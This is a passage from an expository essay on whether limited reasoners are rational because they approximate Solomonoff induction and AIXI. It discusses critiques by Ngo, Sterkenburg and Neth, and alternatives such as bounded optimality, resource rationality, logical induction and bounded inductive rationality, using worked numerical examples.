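The universal mixture would recover in this example, because it also contains the hypothesis that the action is always 1 and observations always copy it. But Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that for some incomputable sequences of actions, the mixture never converges to the rule that each observation copies the action before it.

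Wyeth and Hutter note that rescaling its predictions to sum to 1 lets the vote learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions, though they doubt that this extends to environments with chance. The failure also depends on an adversary picking the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce a sequence that defeats its predictions. Reflective oracles remove the problem by including the agent's policy among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. They think its main limitation is that it still describes an agent with unbounded computation, so it isn't clear how it would apply to an agent that improves itself.

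## Does approximating the ideal make an agent rational?

A Bayesian agent with a short list of hypotheses uses the same rule as Solomonoff's vote, and a well-trained network can come close to a vote over the sources of its training data. It is tempting to conclude that such agents are rational because they approximate the ideal. The argument has three premises:

1. A reasoner with unlimited time and memory ought to predict by a weighted vote of all programs, and act on those predictions.
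2. A limited reasoner ought to come as close to this as it can.
3. Ordinary Bayesian agents come close to it.

If all three are true, ordinary Bayesian agents are rational to the extent that they approximate the ideal. Solomonoff took a similar view in 1997, when he wrote that his theory could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg quotes this remark and then criticises it. Hutter treats AIXI as the same kind of standard for agents that act.

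### The ideal as a standard

The case for treating the ideal as rational is stronger for prediction than for action. A weighted vote of every program consistent with the past learns every computable source, and its total loss exceeds that of any computable method by at most a fixed number of bits. No computable predictor can match this. But a bad universal prior can stop AIXI, the agent that uses such a vote to choose actions, from ever exploring.

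Even for prediction, the guarantee concerns the long run. When a deterministic program generates the sequence, the probability that the vote assigns to the correct next symbol approaches 1, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that it does so more slowly than any computable function. As with the black ravens, the vote always assigns some probability to the pattern breaking at a later step whose number has a short description.

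A critic might add that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr defends ideal epistemology, the study of what a reasoner without human limitations ought to believe, by examining what we mean when we evaluate beliefs and why we evaluate them. Sterkenburg takes the aim of ideal epistemology to be finding robust norms that real people can approximate but never satisfy. Arithmetic shows why such norms are attractive. A tired person with ten seconds may reasonably guess that 17 × 24 is about 400, and a rested person with a pencil should do better. Our expectations of each depend on which limitations we take into account, but the correct answer is 408 for both.

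*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) replies that idealised epistemology can't establish robust norms by itself, because someone has to confirm that its central results also hold in less ideal settings. Even if Carr is right that some ideal exists, it may not be Solomonoff's. A perfect reasoner could compute from any coherent prior, and a subjective Bayesian would deny that rationality requires a particular one.

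### A different kind of process

In *Against strong bayesianism*, Richard Ngo objects that an ideal Bayesian isn't thinking at all. He compares it to Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that consists only of an enormous lookup table. Ngo supposes that the table contains the best action for every series of inputs that could arrive in a million years. The machine would behave like a perfect agent throughout, but we would learn nothing about reasoning by studying it. Covering every possible 300-bit input would take about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

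Solomonoff induction simulates every possible universe and deletes those that don't fit the observations. Ngo argues that real reasoning consists largely of finding ways to avoid such a search, so we shouldn't expect to learn much about thinking from a different operation that gives the same results only in the infinite limit.

In the discussion of Ngo's post, one commenter replies that scientists learn from infinite limits all the time. Thermodynamics describes systems with infinitely many particles, and engineers apply it to finite ones. Ngo grants that such limits can be extremely useful but thinks we have to check whether they are in each new field. For example, the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are useless for matrices of any practical size.

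Another commenter compares Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine with the greatest possible efficiency. No one can build it, but a good engine designer knows about it. The comparison is helpful partly because it fails when designers try to measure how close they are to the ideal. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half its heat into work, so an engineer whose engine achieves 40% knows it has reached four fifths of the maximum. The designer of a predictor has no such figure. She can search for programs that predict the record better than her predictor does, and each one she finds shows that it falls short by at least a certain amount. But the search never ends, so no general method can show that a predictor is close to the ideal.

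Ngo also doubts that "be more like an ideal Bayesian" is useful advice, and illustrates this with a dialogue between Alice, a literal-minded agnostic, and Bob, a Bayesian. Alice proposes to consider every sceptical hypothesis she can think of, describe the whole universe in each one, and calculate her probabilities to many decimal places, as an ideal Bayesian would. She also proposes to stop testing her theories by making predictions, because an ideal Bayesian can judge a theory equally well after seeing the evidence. Bob has to reject each suggestion. People need to make predictions, for instance, because otherwise they invent explanations after seeing the evidence.

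Critics reply that Bob concedes nothing important. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose view Ngo was attacking, had written that an approximation "works to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation". That is a claim about why methods succeed, so a person can accept it and still use a rough method to save time. Ngo accepted that he hadn't properly rebutted this statement and replaced it in his post with another quotation. He still thinks useful habits, such as starting from base rates, would be better justified if each had to be defended on its own merits.

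### When getting closer makes things worse

Alice's mistake is to copy one feature of the ideal without the others that make it useful. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described the general problem in 1956 in their theory of the second best. If we can't meet one condition for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may leave us worse off.

Suppose 1% of a doctor's patients have a certain disease, and a positive test is 20 times as likely in a patient who has it as in one who doesn't. After a positive test, the probability of disease is about 17%. The doctor mistakenly thinks that 4% of patients have the disease and that a positive test is only 5 times as likely in those who do. Her mistakes almost cancel out, so she also arrives at about 17%.

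Now she learns the correct figure for the test. She has one mistake left instead of two, but her answer rises to 45%. If surgery is worthwhile only above 30%, she will operate on patients she would rightly have left alone before. If she had instead corrected her estimate of how common the disease is, her answer would have fallen to 5%, and she might have skipped a scan that was worthwhile above 10%.

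Approximating Solomonoff induction can go wrong in a similar way. In *Limited agents need approximate induction*, Manfred (2015) imagines running a time-limited version on the largest supercomputer to predict share prices from a 50-year record. The machine tries a vast number of programs and runs out of time before it finds a useful one that reproduces every price exactly. Methods that work in practice resemble the ideal less, but they produce a prediction because they smooth the data, discard some of it as noise, and accept models that are only roughly right.

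Manfred suggests reconciling the two approaches by adding a list of errors to a rough model, which turns it into an exact program. If a 1,000-bit model gets 1% of a million-bit record wrong, listing the 10,000 errors takes about 81,000 bits, so the corrected program is still far shorter than the record. The ideal therefore gives weight to some simple models that are slightly wrong. This explains why a rough model can deserve trust, but not how a limited agent should find one.

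In her 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts*, the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that getting closer to the ideal is beneficial under certain conditions. She considers people with incoherent degrees of belief, such as the person in the first section who gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each. The squared error of these beliefs is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. The table shows two ways that person could become less incoherent.

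| Rain | No rain | Sure loss on $1 tickets | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 5 cents | 0.03 | 1.53 |

The second row lies on the straight line from her present beliefs to the nearest coherent ones, 0.5 and 0.5. Moving along this line reduces her error whether or not it rains. The beliefs in the third row are even more coherent, but they are much less accurate if it stays dry. So becoming more coherent is guaranteed to make her more accurate only if she moves in the right direction and we measure distance in a way that suits the measure of accuracy.

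Staffel's argument supports the premise that limited reasoners should come close to the ideal, but only in following the rules of probability. It doesn't show that they should come close to any particular prior. For predictors, a small average log loss gives some assurance of the same kind, but such a predictor can still do very badly in a rare environment.

A defender of the argument could also say that only the agent's conclusions have to be close to the ideal's. The doctor's two mistakes would then not matter, because her answer was nearly right. But Daoust finds a problem with comparing conclusions too. A fair comparison requires giving a person's ideal counterpart the same information she has, which is sometimes impossible. For example, a person who knows that she has just made a mistake in her sums should trust her answer less. A perfect reasoner makes no such mistakes, so it can't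 know this about itself, and its confidence doesn't show how confident she should be.

### When a rough answer is as hard as an exact one

The advice to come as close as possible also assumes that a limited agent can get reasonably close at a reasonable cost. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, reports that Johan Kwisthout and colleagues disproved this in 2011 for many common problems of statistical inference. No efficient method can solve all cases of these problems even approximately, whatever fixed accuracy we ask for. (Like most results of this kind, it relies on the widely believed but unproven assumption that some puzzles have no fast general solution.)

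We can see why with a puzzle about 100 on/off switches. Given a long list of conditions on the switches, we want to know whether any setting meets them all. Checking one setting is easy, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every such list.

Suppose a machine sets the switches at random and tosses a coin. It rings a bell if the coin lands heads and the switches meet every condition, or if the coin lands tails and 200 further coins all land heads. If the bell rings, how likely is it that the first coin landed heads?

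If at least one setting meets the conditions, the first case has a probability of at least ½ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the second has a probability of ½ × 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the answer is almost exactly 1. If no setting meets them, the answer is 0. An estimate within 0.4 of the answer is enough to distinguish these two possibilities, so anyone who could always produce such estimates quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

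This result concerns the hardest cases. Many inferences are much easier because their structure allows shortcuts. For example, context tree weighting computes the exact average of the predictions of more than 200 billion trees. Such calculations are feasible because of their structure rather than because they are approximate, and Davis points out that an approximation may even take more work than an exact computation.

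A feasible approximation may still not be the best use of an agent's time. According to Davis, Thomas Icard showed in 2018 that simple non-Bayesian heuristics can outperform approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources. Suppose an agent chooses between two options each day. A full Bayesian calculation would give one of them a 0.7 probability of being right, but the agent has time to draw only one random sample from that distribution. It then picks the right option with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the left-hand option is right on 65% of days, an agent that always picks it without calculating anything will do better.

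### What counts as close

The remaining premise is that ordinary Bayesian agents come close to the ideal. Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor comes close to it in the relevant sense. For any such predictor, we can find a universal machine and a set of finite limits under which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction.

A gambler may believe that red becomes less likely each time it comes up. We can build this rule into a universal machine, just as we can build in a string, so that a one-bit program selects it. If we limit the search to one-bit programs, we get only the gambler's prediction. As we raise the limits, we recover the full weighted vote for this machine. This textbook case of bad reasoning is therefore an early stage in approximating the ideal.

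Sterkenburg compares this with the complaint that Bayesianism is empty because we can reconstruct any conclusion, after the fact, as the result of some Bayesian inference. If every method is an approximation, then calling a method an approximation doesn't explain why it works. Whether researchers ought to aim at the ideal is a separate question for him, but he finds little content in that advice either. It amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and it doesn't determine which machine to use or which approximation is better in the short term.

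We can answer part of the charge by fixing the machine and the measure of distance in advance. The gambler's predictions are then further from the vote than those of many other predictors, which is a definite mathematical claim. But a small distance from the vote is evidence of rationality only if we had a good reason to pick that machine.

Defenders of Solomonoff prediction usually say that the choice of machine matters little because the predictions from different machines converge. They also say that incomputability matters little because we can use computable approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth argues that they can't give both answers, because the approximations need not converge.

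Suppose two agents consider all programs of up to 100 bits, each on its own machine. The true source takes 90 bits on the first machine and 110 on the second. Under the full theory, the extra 20 bits would add at most about 20 bits to the second agent's log loss. Under the 100-bit limit, the second agent never considers the true program. The first agent learns the source, but the second may keep predicting badly however much data they share.

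Raising the limit doesn't remove the problem. By Putnam's diagonal argument, every computable prior gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence, and that sequence can differ between priors. For example, a prior that treats each bit as a fair coin toss gives zero probability to an endless row of 0s, but another computable prior can give that row a probability of one half. After a million 0s, the second prior is almost certain that every later bit will be 0, while the first still gives this a probability of zero. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart about such pairs. If one prior allows for something that the other rules out, it must give some probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

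We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. For instance, two speed priors on ordinary machines will both make few errors on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. Neth would say this gives up the original aim, because the agents then share an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability. A subjective Bayesian would not see this as a loss, because they never expected a prior without assumptions.

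Another reply is that the agent's real prior is the incomputable one, and the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could have such a prior. But a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. The agent would then have only an approximation, which would lack the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive.

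### Judging the program by its results

If closeness to the ideal doesn't make a limited agent rational, we need another standard. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) proposes judging reasoning by how well it serves the agent's goals. Infinitely many conclusions follow from any set of premises, and the rules of logic and probability don't determine which are worth drawing. A waiter who brings three dishes to a table and learns who ordered two of them infers who ordered the third because he has to serve it to someone. Icard quotes Alan Turing, who thought that such choices distinguish a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one.

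Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had given this idea a precise form in 1995, under the name bounded optimality. They asked which program an agent should run:

best program = the program l with the largest V(l, M, E), among all programs that run on the machine M

Here V(l, M, E) is the expected reward when the machine M runs the program l in the environments E. Computation time lowers a program's value only through its effects, such as a missed deadline.

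One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a letter arrives every 0.4 seconds. One program reads a postcode in 0.2 seconds and gets 90% right, while another takes 0.5 seconds and would get 97% right. The slower program never finishes in time, so the faster one is better. On a machine twice as fast, the slower program needs only 0.25 seconds and becomes the better choice, though neither program has to resemble an ideal Bayesian.

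A program meets this standard if no other program for the same machine does better, so the standard is always possible to meet. But designing such a program is hard, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits and usually no practical way to find the best one. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does as well on sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine.

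They used this standard to handle unknown deadlines. If we have a good program for every known deadline, we can run the one-second version, then the two-second version, then the four-second version and so on, and use the latest finished answer when time runs out. The last version to finish always had more than a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

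Bounded optimality still needs a prior, because the best program depends on how likely each environment in E is, and the designer has to supply those probabilities. If she uses the universal prior, V becomes the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, and the choice of universal machine matters again. The ideal then helps define the score we use to compare programs, but a program can score well without working anything like AIXI.

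### Resource rationality

Psychologists use a related standard to explain human thought. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths described it in 2020 as resource-rational analysis. Among the procedures that a human brain could carry out, the resource-rational one has the greatest

expected value of the resulting decisions − expected cost of the time and effort they take

In the earlier example, an agent that drew one sample from a 70:30 distribution was right 58% of the time. Following the majority of three samples raises this to about 61%, and following the majority of five raises it to about 63%. Unlimited sampling gives only 70%. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each sample deducts a fixed amount. Before deductions, the first sample adds 0.08 points on average compared with guessing, and the second and third together add about 0.034. Drawing those two is therefore worthwhile only if each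 deducts less than 0.017. If each sample deducts between 0.017 and 0.08, the best policy is to draw one and act on it.

A perfect Bayesian would always choose the most probable answer, but Davis notes that in many experiments the proportions of people's answers match the probabilities instead. This may be because each person draws a single sample, which would produce the same pattern. Researchers have similarly explained anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered, by proposing that people stop sampling early because drawing more samples takes time and effort.

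Such explanations depend on how much time or effort thinking is assumed to take. A researcher who can choose that amount freely can make the theory predict one sample, three or five, whichever fits the data. The theory then risks becoming as empty as the claim that every predictor approximates Solomonoff's, so the time or effort needs to be measured separately.

Finding the best procedure can also take more computation than solving the original problem. To work out that one sample was enough, we had to know that the distribution was 70:30, and an agent that knew this wouldn't need to sample. Lieder and Griffiths therefore don't require people to do the calculation each time. Evolution, or experience with many similar problems, may have led people to a good procedure. Davis objects that most of these models still start from the ideal Bayesian solution and approximate it with less computation,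 without explaining how people come to represent a problem one way rather than another. He wants researchers to optimise the representation and the procedure together.

### Logical induction

A perfect Bayesian is certain of every mathematical truth, because the rules of probability give all logical consequences a probability of 1. A limited reasoner may not know whether the trillionth digit of π is a 7, and a probability of about 0.1 seems reasonable for her. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a theory, called logical induction, of such beliefs.

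"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. If the price of a statement is 0.6, a trader can pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the statement is true. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, and a separate process proves more theorems. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

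This is a Dutch book argument adapted to limited opponents. If the reasoner kept pricing a statement and its negation at 0.6 each, a simple trader could sell both tickets every day for a sure profit of 20 cents. If it kept pricing statements about digits of π at 0.3 when only a tenth of them are true, another trader could profit by selling those. So a logical inductor must eventually correct both faults. But it may misprice a statement whose truth only a very long calculation would reveal, because no fast trader can exploit the error.

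Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices converge and that the limiting prices obey the rules of probability. The limit also dominates the universal prior, so it has the same guarantee as Solomonoff's. This is consistent with Putnam's argument because the limit isn't computable. Each day's prices are computable, but an agent that predicted each bit from that day's prices would still fail on some computable sequence.

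The proposed algorithm needs far too much computation to be practical, because it considers more and more traders and searches by brute force for prices at which they can't profit. The guarantees also concern only the long run. If we replaced the prices of the first billion days with nonsense, the reasoner would still count as a logical inductor. The guarantees are therefore open to the same objection as Solomonoff's, that they are useless for a short record.

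### Bounded inductive rationality

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach of logical induction from belief to choice in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent must not overestimate its own rewards in the long run, and it may ignore a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects only if rewards fell short of that hypothesis's predictions when the agent tested it. The agent has to keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis.

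They construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, and the highest bidder that can afford its bid makes the decision, pays the bid and collects the reward. Suppose the agent chooses each day between a certain reward of 0.5 and a ticket that pays 1 if some distant digit of π is a 7. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 1 loses about 0.9 on average each time it wins the auction, so it soon runs out of money. One that recommends the certain reward and promises 0.5 breaks even and can keep bidding.

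Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance so that it can try again. If the allowances total 1,000 after a million decisions, the hypothesis that overestimates the ticket's value can win at most about 1,100 of them, or roughly 0.1%. As long as the total allowance grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the share of wasted decisions shrinks to zero.

The agent needs only slightly more computing time per decision than the hypotheses it tests, a far smaller overhead than that of AIXI's approximations. It also copes with other agents that predict it, because it judges a recommendation by its results and doesn't need a complete model of them. Two such agents can settle into cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, though the theory also allows mutual defection.

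But each hypothesis predicts the reward for the present decision only, so the theory doesn't cover plans that give up reward now for more later. The requirement to keep testing hypotheses is also dangerous in a world with traps, as it was for Thompson sampling, because the agent will eventually test a hypothesis that predicts a high reward for an irreversible mistake.
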